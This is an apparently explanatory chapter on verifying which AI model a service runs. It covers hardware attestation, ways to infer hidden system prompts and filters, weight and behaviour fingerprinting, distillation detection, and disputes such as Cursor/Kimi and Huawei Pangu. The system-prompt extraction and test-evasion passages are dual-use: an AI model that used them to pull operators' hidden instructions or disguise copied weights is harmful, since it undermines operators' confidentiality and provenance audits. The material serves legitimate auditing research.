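Attestation lets the customer check a statement signed by the hardware instead of inferring the model's identity from its answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what is inside. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the program or the model's weights changes. It signs the hash with a key the manufacturer installed. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Cai and colleagues examined this approach in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution in APIs for open models.

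Attestation can catch a change too small to affect the answers noticeably. For instance, a quantized copy has a different hash from the original. But customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, its handling of the keys and the security of the chip. They also need the correct hash for comparison. Anyone can compute it for a model with public weights, but only the developer can supply it for a closed model, so a match shows that the provider is running the file the developer named. It doesn't reveal the file's size, training data or origin.

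Customers also need to know that the attested machine produced their answers. An ordinary server that relays their requests could send some of them elsewhere. An encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment prevents this, if customers can verify where it ends. The hash must also cover the software around the model. Otherwise the provider could add instructions before a request reaches the protected environment, or change the answer after it leaves.

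Zhang and colleagues write that openly released models served with attestation eliminate the question of where answers come from, but this is true only if the attestation covers the whole path from request to answer. Attestation also requires the provider's cooperation, and the operator of a shadow API that sells a substitute has no reason to cooperate.

### Prompts, filters and retrieval

A service may run exactly the model it advertises and still give different answers than the model would alone, because of other components around it. If the model is available through a plain API, an outsider can send the same questions to the service and the API. A consistent difference suggests an additional layer, though it might also come from different settings or a different model version.

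A system prompt can show up in the token count. If a customer's message is 12 tokens long and the API reports 76 input tokens, the other 64 were added to the message. The small fixed difference in token count between Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 was a clue of this kind. But some of the extra tokens may only mark where each message begins and ends, and a provider can leave hidden text out of the reported count. A system prompt may also show up in behavior that persists across unrelated topics, such as using a fixed name or refusing to discuss competitors.

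Models sometimes reveal their system prompts, but they can also invent plausible ones. Investigators can check a recovered prompt in several ways:

- They can recover it again in new conversations, using different approaches. An invented prompt tends to change from one attempt to the next, whereas a real one should keep the same wording. Consistency isn't proof, because a model may recite another company's prompt that it memorised in training.
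- They can compare its length with the number of unexplained input tokens. For Ox Alpha, this would mean comparing the text that DEJAN published with the fixed difference that other developers had measured.
- They can test an arbitrary detail. If the text tells the model to give temperatures in Celsius before Fahrenheit, the product should do so and the plain model should not. A general instruction to be helpful is useless for this purpose, because nearly every model behaves that way already.

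Z.ai's announcement confirmed that DEJAN had identified the right developer, but it did not confirm the wording of the prompt.

A filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model can reply faster than the model, often in the same words every time. A filter on the output may cut off an answer partway through or remove text that has already appeared. A refusal by the model itself usually varies in wording and refers to the request. These signs are only suggestive, since a developer can train a model to refuse in fixed words, and a filter can use a second language model to write its refusals. Some APIs confirm that a filter has acted by returning a specific code.

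Retrieval is easier to demonstrate if the investigator controls a document that the product can search. The investigator adds a harmless invented fact, such as a made-up name for a meeting room, and asks the product about it. A correct answer within hours almost certainly came from retrieval, because retraining takes much longer. If the product stops repeating the fact after the investigator deletes it, the evidence is stronger, since editing a document doesn't change the model. When the investigator can't alter the sources, correct answers about events after the model's training ended are weaker evidence, because the supplier may have retrained the model or put recent information in the system prompt.

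Suppliers can make some of this work unnecessary by publishing their system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. These prompts cover only certain products. Anthropic's don't apply to its API, for example, and a company that builds an assistant on that API writes its own. One company has already gone to court over the extraction of its system prompt. Investigators can also use published prompts to test their methods. If a technique returns invented text from a product whose prompt is public, they have little reason to trust it on a product whose prompt is secret.

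## Was a model built from another developer's weights?

A provider can serve exactly the model it advertises without revealing whose weights that model started from. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2 and presented it as its own. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn took only hours to discover that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fynn had routed the tool's traffic through a program that records outgoing requests. In one request, the name of the model being called included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

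Cursor fixed the flaw that had exposed the model's name, but confirmed that it had built on Kimi. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi at launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined the model.

The identifier was much better evidence than a model's own account of its origin, because Cursor's staff had no reason to put Kimi's name on a model that wasn't built from Kimi. It was also better evidence than a match between the two models' tokenizers would have been. Together, the identifier and the admission made a statistical test unnecessary.

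Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. VentureBeat reports this as a share of all the compute, The Decoder as a share of the pretraining. Either way, the figure is Cursor's own, and it measures compute rather than how far the weights moved. Even if Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, its model would still descend from Kimi.

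### Derivation, disclosure and permission

Moonshot said it was proud that Cursor had built on Kimi, and that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor had therefore used another developer's weights without saying so, but with permission. VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution requirements of Kimi's licence, which a company can break by not giving credit even if it is allowed to build on the model.

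A provenance test checks whether one model descends from another. It can't determine whether the use was lawful, which depends on the licence and any private agreement between the companies. In the reverse of Cursor's case, a company could openly name its base model but use it in a way the licence forbids.

Researchers also differ on what counts as descent. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes fine-tuning, merging, quantization and formal distillation. It excludes training on text that another model wrote, which can make two models behave alike even if they share no weights.

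### Why a model's origin stays in its weights

A developer training a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts. Two developers who start with different random numbers end up with very different weights, even if they use the same design and their models behave similarly. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from that model's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

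Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, explain this using singular values, which also reveal a model's hidden dimension. Each singular value measures how strongly a weight matrix responds to one direction in its input. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow had earlier found that removing the largest singular values badly damages a model, and that fine-tuning mostly alters the directions with small ones. Removing the small ones did more harm after fine-tuning than before, which suggests that fine-tuning stores what the model learns in those directions. The large singular values should therefore still show where the model came from.

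Wang and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 2 7B. Its singular values differed by an average of 0.0002 from those of four fine-tuned versions and by an average of 0.0183 from those of four unrelated models. But the unrelated models had different architectures, so some of that gap may reflect their design rather than their separate training.

### Disguised copies

Someone who copies a model can change its weights without changing its behaviour. In simplified form, each attention layer (the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another) multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. One entry in the product might combine the query weights (2, 3) with the key weights (4, 5):

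2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23

If the copier doubles the query weights from (2, 3) to (4, 6) and halves the key weights from (4, 5) to (2, 2.5), their dot product is still 8 + 15 = 23. Reversing both original lists gives (3, 2) and (5, 4), and the dot product is again 15 + 8 = 23. A program that compared only the query weights would find large differences, although the model produces the same answers.

Wang and colleagues' GhostSpec method compares products of attention matrices instead of the separate matrices. For each attention layer, it multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, then calculates the singular values of both products. It keeps the largest values and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If the two models have different numbers of layers, GhostSpec looks for the best way to match the layers, with a penalty for skipping any. It then converts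 the average difference between matched layers into a similarity score between 0 and 1.

GhostSpec scored a copy of Llama 2 7B with shuffled weights at 0.976 against the original, the same as Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tuned version. An older method that also compares weights gave Vicuna 0.999 but the shuffled copy only 0.386. GhostSpec also matched the original to a version that developers had retrained after removing 70% of its weights, with a score of 0.965.

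GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987 across 55 pairs of models. F1 combines precision, the share of accusations that are correct, with recall, the share of true descendants that the test finds. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on these same pairs, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. One unrelated model, OPT-6.7B, scored 0.50 against Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.00 for Qwen2.5-7B.

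They also trained a small Llama model to move its singular values away from the original's while keeping its abilities, and found it hard to do both. This is encouraging for detection, but they tested only one model, with about one billion parameters.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco, the networking and security company, offers a free tool that combines several kinds of evidence. Its Model Provenance Kit first compares the models' published settings, such as their architecture. If those leave room for doubt, it compares the weights in five ways:

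- the geometric relationships between the vectors that represent different tokens
- the lengths of those vectors, which reflect how often each token appeared in training
- the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the individual weight values in a sample of matching layers, which should be almost uncorrelated if the models trained independently

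The kit combines these into one score and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer although neither descends from the other, so counting the match would wrongly suggest a common origin.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and reported four errors, or 96.4% accuracy. Some pairs were chosen to be hard, such as Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama design. Those two have the same architecture, unlike the unrelated models in the first GhostSpec experiment. The kit correctly judged them unrelated, which shows that it detects more than a shared design.

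These figures come from Cisco's tests of its own product, on pairs it selected. Cisco says the four errors were all real descendants that the tool missed after extreme changes, such as a cut from 12 layers to 4 or a completely new vocabulary. That would mean the tool wrongly flagged none of the 56 unrelated pairs. But 56 pairs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate that would matter in a search of a large catalogue. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated pairs would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on 56 of them.

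The choice of similarity formula also matters, especially for normalisation layers, whose weights are often all positive and of similar size. Suppose one model has the weights (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and an unrelated model has (1.1, 0.9, 1.0). Their cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, is 0.99 out of 1. This is high only because every weight is close to 1. If the investigator first subtracts each list's average, the similarity falls to −0.5. The investigator therefore can't interpret a similarity of 99% without knowing what unrelated models score on the same measure.

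### Comparing answers with a candidate parent

Weight-based tests need a copy of both models. If the suspect model is available only through an API, the investigator has to compare the two models' answers instead. A classifier such as LLMmap may not have a fine-tuned model in its catalogue, but a provenance test checks only whether the suspect model descends from one particular candidate.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare the first token that a suspect model and its possible parent each produce after short random prompts. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because unrelated models would agree on those too. They also compare the suspect with several control models unrelated to the possible parent. No fixed level of agreement can prove descent, since heavy fine-tuning lowers agreement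 and similar training data raises it.

The method flags a suspect only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control model. Suppose the suspect gives the same token as the candidate on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 310. If the suspect were equally close to both, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. A gap of 325 to 310 would arise about one time in four.

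In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, precision was 90% to 95%, so 5% to 10% of the accusations were wrong. Recall was 80% to 90%. The models had 30 million to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

The result can depend on which models are used as controls. If an investigator compares two coding models and uses only general chatbots as controls, the coding models may look related because they learned from similar code. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade the test. A developer who knew about the test could add noise to the model's answers.

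### Choosing more revealing questions

Random prompts waste many queries on answers that most models share. Two later methods take opposite approaches to finding prompts on which a model's descendants, but not other models, will agree with it.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that picks two tokens at random and searches for a prompt that makes the base model give the first a slightly higher probability than the second, with both well ahead of every other token. A model built from the base model's weights usually keeps the two tokens in the same order, while an unrelated model is about as likely to reverse them. Over 100 such prompts, an unrelated model would match the base model about 50 times, and the chance of 75 or more matches would be less than one in a million.

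That calculation assumes that unrelated models behave like coin tosses, which is only roughly true. Hu and colleagues therefore set the threshold by testing models known to be unrelated. They used five base models, with 463 fine-tuned or otherwise further trained versions and 230 quantized ones. LLMPrint identified most of the descendants and almost never labeled an unrelated model as one. The descendants it missed tended to score much lower than their base models on standard benchmarks, so heavy damage to a model can also hide its origin.

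LLMPrint needs full access to the base model to find the prompts, but only text from the suspect. The base model's owner has full access, as does anyone else if the weights are public. If the suspect's API returns token probabilities, the investigator can read its token preferences directly instead of sending each prompt repeatedly. However, the prompts must reach the model unchanged, and a product that adds a long system prompt might alter these fragile preferences.

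*STEMMA* uses confident mistakes instead of near ties. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where a copying error that appears in two texts suggests that one scribe copied the other or that both used the same source. Correct passages provide little evidence of who copied whom. Similarly, two models that make the same unusual mistake are more likely to have a common origin than two that both correctly name the capital of Norway.

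The method uses multiple-choice questions that the base model gets wrong. The base model must clearly favor its wrong answer and give the same answer when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. The investigator then counts how often the suspect model repeats the base model's errors.

One demonstration used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. On 40 randomly chosen questions, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the base on 32, and a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Blind guessing among four options would produce about 10 matches, so the selection had removed almost all the agreement that comes from ordinary knowledge.

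Across 770 pairs of models, *STEMMA* found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. In a second test, which varied how a service runs its model, such as its settings, it found 93.5% at the same false-positive rate. The investigator needs the base model's logits but only text from the suspect model. As with the method of Nikolić and colleagues, the results apply to developers who don't try to evade the test.

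### Shared mistakes about obscure facts

The same reasoning works with open questions about rare facts, such as the year a provincial museum opened. A model that doesn't know the answer often guesses, and there are many plausible years. Suppose two unrelated models have a 1 in 20 chance of naming the same year when both are wrong. Over 100 questions that both get wrong, chance would produce about five matching answers, so 25 matches would need another explanation.

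Two models may share mistakes because they descend from the same weights, or because both developers trained on the same faulty source, such as a web page that gives the wrong year for an event. To reduce the risk of confusing the two, an investigator can put the same questions to many unrelated models and drop any mistake that several of them share. It is harder to rule out that one model learned its mistakes from the other's answers, which can happen without any copying of weights. Shared mistakes alone therefore show that two models are connected, but not that one was built from the other's weights.

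Differences between two models' errors are weaker evidence than matches. A developer can correct an inherited mistake with further training, and a product with retrieval can look up the right answer, so a low number of shared errors doesn't show that a company trained its model from scratch.

### More than one ancestor

Developers often build on models that are already derived from others. For example, Chang and colleagues list AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA made from a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek had made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A test that returns a single best match can't identify the whole chain. Developers also merge models, so a model can have more than one direct parent.

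*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a list of a suspect model's likely ancestors. The method measures how far the suspect's answers are from those of each candidate. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than chance would explain, the method adds it to the list and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when the remaining candidates look equally distant.

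Suppose five candidates are at distances of 0.42, 0.55, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. The first stands out and goes on the list. Among the other four, the one at 0.55 stands out and is also added. The last three distances are too similar to separate the candidates, so the list has two models.

With enough prompts, the list should contain every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 candidates on average. The models had at most 3 billion parameters.

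This guarantee covers only the risk of missing a true ancestor, so the method can still accuse an innocent developer. It may list an unrelated model that is noticeably closer to the suspect than the other candidates are, perhaps because its developer used similar data. The guarantee also doesn't cover a parent that the investigator left out of the candidates. In that case, the method may name another of the parent's descendants if one is included. Qiu and colleagues see such tools as a first screening before an expert examines the models more closely.

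### Nemotron and Qwen

The best way to check a provenance test is to use it on models whose origins are already known. NVIDIA's Nemotron family is useful for this because NVIDIA documents which models it built from Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama and which from its own weights. Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL examined whether two kinds of fingerprint reflect these different origins.

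The researchers used the weight comparisons in Cisco's kit on a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL's method compares models' behaviour, using the logits each produces for a fixed set of input tokens. Its catalogue had 1,159 models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the nearest neighbours in each catalogue (15 for Cisco's and 100 for VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models.

They then divided that share by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue and called the result enrichment. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue but 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models with Qwen weights, so the enrichment was 20.9 / 12.0, or 1.74. An enrichment of 1 would mean that Qwen models were as common among the neighbours as in the whole catalogue.

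| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Enrichment, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Enrichment, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

Both methods put the groups in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups at random, an ordering this strong appeared at most about twice in 100,000 attempts. For all Nemotron models together, the enrichment was 1.46 with VAIL's method and 1.27 with Cisco's. The 95% confidence interval for Cisco's figure ran from 0.99 to 1.56, so that enrichment could have been due to chance.

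These are averages, and individual models varied too much for the neighbour share to classify any one of them. In Cisco's catalogue, the share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models with Qwen weights and for those with NVIDIA's own. With only 15 neighbours per model, an average of 20.9% is about three Qwen models, compared with about two expected from the catalogue as a whole. The share also misses some relatives, because other Nemotron models built from Qwen count as NVIDIA's.

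The middle row of the table may be a case where similar behaviour wrongly suggests shared weights. NVIDIA also used Qwen models to generate training data, so some models without Qwen weights may have learned to behave like Qwen. That would explain why VAIL's behavioural method found Qwen neighbours for them that Cisco's weight-based method did not. Chang and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, along with chance and differences between the catalogues.

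They say a match should lead to further investigation but can't by itself prove descent. It doesn't show which model came first, whether Alibaba has any access to a product that uses a Nemotron model, or whether that product is unsafe. A fault in a base model can survive further training, but the investigator has to test the new model to find out whether it did.

### Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it said it had trained from scratch. A few days later an anonymous group named HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group claimed that Huawei had used upcycling, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and then training further.

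The accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) relied on a simple measurement. For each layer, the paper calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices, a measure of how widely they are spread. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. After rescaling, the two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

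Across the twelve models compared, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves barely changed in several known derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen was therefore unusual and deserved an explanation.

It was still weak evidence for a serious accusation. Yoon and colleagues gave no false-positive rate, and some pairs of Qwen models reached a correlation of 0.9 despite differing in size or design. Smooth curves can also easily produce high correlations. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5 have a correlation of 0.98 simply because both rise. If developers' training methods tend to produce curves of similar shape, unrelated models can match closely.

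*Who Built This Model?* (2026), a later comparison of fingerprinting methods, adds to this doubt by reporting that a method abbreviated as PDF gave high scores to models with independent origins. Yoon and colleagues call their method "parameter distribution fingerprinting", so PDF is probably the same one. If it is, a high score for Pangu and Qwen is weak evidence of where Pangu came from.

zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in the code that Huawei published with the model. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can run newly trained weights with someone else's published code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* quotes Huawei as saying that some basic components drew on open-source code.

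Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the main claim on 5 July. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither the removal nor HonestAGI's anonymity is evidence for either side, since anyone can repeat the measurement on the public weights.

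Wang and colleagues later tested the same models with GhostSpec. Their method is a useful second check because it rescales the singular values in each layer, and so discards the overall spread of the weights that HonestAGI had measured. Some of their scores were:

| Pair of models | GhostSpec score | Known relationship |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.96 | NVIDIA built the first from the second |
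| Pangu Pro MoE and OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 0.95 | None documented |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.93 | Disputed |
| Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B | 0.78 | None documented |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.77 | Disputed |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Yi-1.5-9B | 0.35 | None documented |

Pangu is almost as close to Qwen2.5-14B as a known descendant is. This strengthens the case against Huawei, because a different measurement of the same weights points to the same source. But Meta's Llama 2 13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, which have no documented connection, scored 0.78, while most unrelated pairs scored near zero. The method can therefore find strong similarity where nobody has alleged copying.

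The table also shows the danger of simply accusing whichever developer's model is the closest match. Pangu scored highest with NVIDIA's OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, not with Qwen2.5-14B. Nobody has suggested that Huawei copied NVIDIA, and the score is probably high because NVIDIA's model is itself a version of Qwen2.5-14B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that there may be a connection but that confirming it would take more evidence. The dispute over Composer 2 ended when Cursor admitted using Kimi, but Huawei has denied using Qwen, and the fingerprints are not precise enough to disprove this. Comparing individual weight values, as Cisco's kit does, would be a stronger test than either of those applied so far, though long training and architecture changes could weaken that signal too.

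Huawei's training records could settle the question. Developers normally save copies of a model as training proceeds. If Huawei started from random weights, the earliest copies of Pangu should not resemble Qwen. If it started from Qwen's weights, the earliest copies should resemble Qwen more closely than the finished model does. An independent examiner would need access to those copies and some assurance that Huawei had not produced them afterwards.

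## Was a model trained on another model's outputs?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It is harder to show than shared weights because the student has its own weights, so comparing them with the teacher's won't reveal a connection. Even a small number of answers can improve a student. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B raised Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 39.8% to 53.4%.

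A student may also have several teachers. The makers of X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a coding model, trained it on data from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, and took the prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer may also have collected a teacher's answers from the web without ever querying the teacher.

Investigators can look for traces of the teacher model in the student model, and the teacher's owner can search its logs for signs that someone was collecting answers. A trace in the student doesn't show how the teacher's text got there, and the logs may show who asked the questions but not what they did with the answers.

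### Style and grammar

A "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs picks up some of the teacher's writing habits, but a simple comparison of wording can't detect those habits. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five open models for tasks that included summarising news and answering questions. Measuring how closely each student's wording matched each candidate teacher's identified the teacher with an AUC of only about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

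Grammar was more revealing. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The old dog slept" became article, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common sequences of four such labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by them. Applied to the students' text, the classifier named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, where guessing would give 20%. (The paper's text and its results table disagree by several points on some tasks.)

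At its best, the classifier misidentified the teacher in nearly three out of ten cases, even though the true teacher was always among the five candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues add that further training or a second teacher could obscure the habits.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues get a stronger signal by measuring how a model has changed. They need an earlier version of it, ideally from before the suspected distillation. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate the loss on those answers under both versions, much as a membership test compares a target model with a reference:

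score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the later version

Suppose there are two candidates:

| Author of the text | Loss, earlier version | Loss, later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The loss on A's text fell sharply between the two versions, which suggests that the developer trained on A's answers in between. An investigator who looked only at the later version would name B as the source, because that version has a lower loss on B's text than on A's. But B's text was already easy to predict before the update.

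In a controlled test, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 students whose scores improved. The method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Using only the loss under the student never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first.

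They then tested the method on seven models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made six of them, and an outside team made the other, s1.1-32B. The method ranked R1 first among ten candidates for all seven.

These tests assume that the true teacher is on the list. To decide whether a model had any of the listed teachers, Rawat and colleagues require the best candidate to beat the second-best by more than a threshold, which they set using models of known origin. When those models included other students of the same teacher, the test detected 13 of the 19 controlled students and produced no false positives when they removed the true teacher from the list. When the threshold came only from students of other teachers, removing the true teacher produced false positives in 5 of 19 cases. Either way, the test detected only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its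 reasoning.

The test detected six of the seven real models, with no false positives, when the threshold for each model was set using the other six. But all seven had the same teacher, so this result is little evidence of how the test would perform on students of a teacher nobody has studied.

The method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they didn't identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. OpenAI's o1 and other closed reasoning models hide their full reasoning or show only a summary, so outsiders are least able to detect distillation from the models whose owners complain about it most. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the teacher had been instructed to answer in a specialised format unknown to the investigator. It rose to 75% after the researchers gave the candidate teachers examples of the student's style.

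Finally, the investigator needs the log probabilities that both versions of the student assign to text the investigator supplies. In practice, this usually requires public weights for both versions.

### Who taught DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS?

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three disputed cases. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Compared with its November 2024 preview, the March 2025 version had moved closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to any other candidate. DeepSeek had released R1 between those two versions.

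For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidates. o1 also uses unusual characters, outside the basic English set, more often than other models, which gave the researchers a second clue. They compared each model's loss on o1's text with those characters intact and with each one replaced by a code. A model that has learned o1's habit should have a higher loss on the replaced text. The gap between the two losses was about 0.06 to 0.07 in four student models they had trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.04 in models not expected to have learned from o1.

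In R1 the gap was 0.94, which is consistent with training on o1's text but more than twelve times the gap in students known to have done so. The reference model for R1 was an older, much smaller DeepSeek model, and the many other differences between the two may account for part of the gap.

For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, the top candidates for the model it learned from were two Chinese models, R1 and the QwQ preview. But the only earlier OpenAI model available as a reference was GPT-2 XL, and Rawat and colleagues call the result highly uncertain. R1 and GPT-OSS could also resemble each other because R1 had learned from o1 and OpenAI had used o1 to train GPT-OSS. The researchers treat all three cases as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research.

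### Evidence from the student's internals

An investigator who has the student's weights can use them to design better test inputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the weights of image classifiers to generate artificial images that the student classified with high confidence. They then sent the same images to each candidate teacher and compared its answers with the student's. With 100 images, they identified the right teacher for up to 89% of students on a simple image set with four candidates, and up to 79% on a harder one with three. Using a related comparison, they identified the right teacher for all ten public text-to-image models they tested.

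Shi and colleagues did not test language models. Their method could fail when matching the teacher counted for less than half of the student's training objective, because the student could then be no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model of the same design. Weak teacher influence is a concern for language models too, because a developer can mix a teacher's answers into a much larger body of other text.

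In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how mixture-of-experts models route tokens. They recorded which experts each subject activated and which experts tended to be activated together. When they couldn't see inside a model, they trained an open mixture-of-experts model to imitate its answers to 280 prompts and measured the imitator's routing instead.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. For each of nine datasets, they trained two versions of a small model, one with R1's answers and one without, and then tried to identify the distilled one. They were right for eight of the nine pairs. The paper's figure of 94% is an average over four subject areas, three of which contain only one to three pairs each. When they used imitations of both teacher and student, they identified all nine correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 512 attempts.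 They never got a student to reveal its teacher's identity.

The main weakness is that a real investigator has no near-identical, undistilled model to compare with the suspect. Li and colleagues show that investigators can use routing patterns to identify which of two near-identical models learned from R1, but not how similar two patterns must be before a single model becomes suspect. They also used only one teacher model.

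Once an investigator knows the teacher, related methods can show what the student learned from it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) feeds a distilled student's answer back into that student, the teacher and the original student before distillation. If the teacher gives a reasoning step a much higher probability than the original student does, the step probably came from the teacher. Other steps may come from the student itself or be common to both models.

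### Planted signals

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's text in advance. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Suppose an ordinary model picks tokens from the favoured half 50% of the time and the watermarked teacher does so 60% of the time. A student trained partly on the teacher's text might do so 52% of the time. In 10,000 of the student's tokens, the owner would then find about 5,200 favoured ones instead of the 5,000 expected by chance. An excess that large would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

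The owner therefore knows the false-positive rate, just as an author who plants a random marker in a document does. But Rawat and colleagues note that further training can often weaken or remove such watermarks. A watermark also doesn't show whether the developer queried the teacher or found its outputs on the web.

A provider could settle that by giving a separate mark only to accounts it suspects. If a new model later showed that mark, the provider would have evidence linking the accounts to the model. None of the public accusations described below includes such evidence.

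### Anthropic's logs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used services that resell it. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with other customers' requests.

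| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies | Request metadata traced to particular researchers; shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |

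DeepSeek's share of the total is about 1%. That could still be enough to affect a model, since the student models in Rawat and colleagues' study improved after training on 1,000 answers.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, in some cases with support from unnamed industry partners. It published one prompt, which it described as an approximation of those it had seen. It did not publish logs, account records or network addresses, or say how often such attributions are wrong. Withholding this material can protect customers' privacy and avoid teaching distillers how to hide, but it also means outsiders have to trust a competitor's account.

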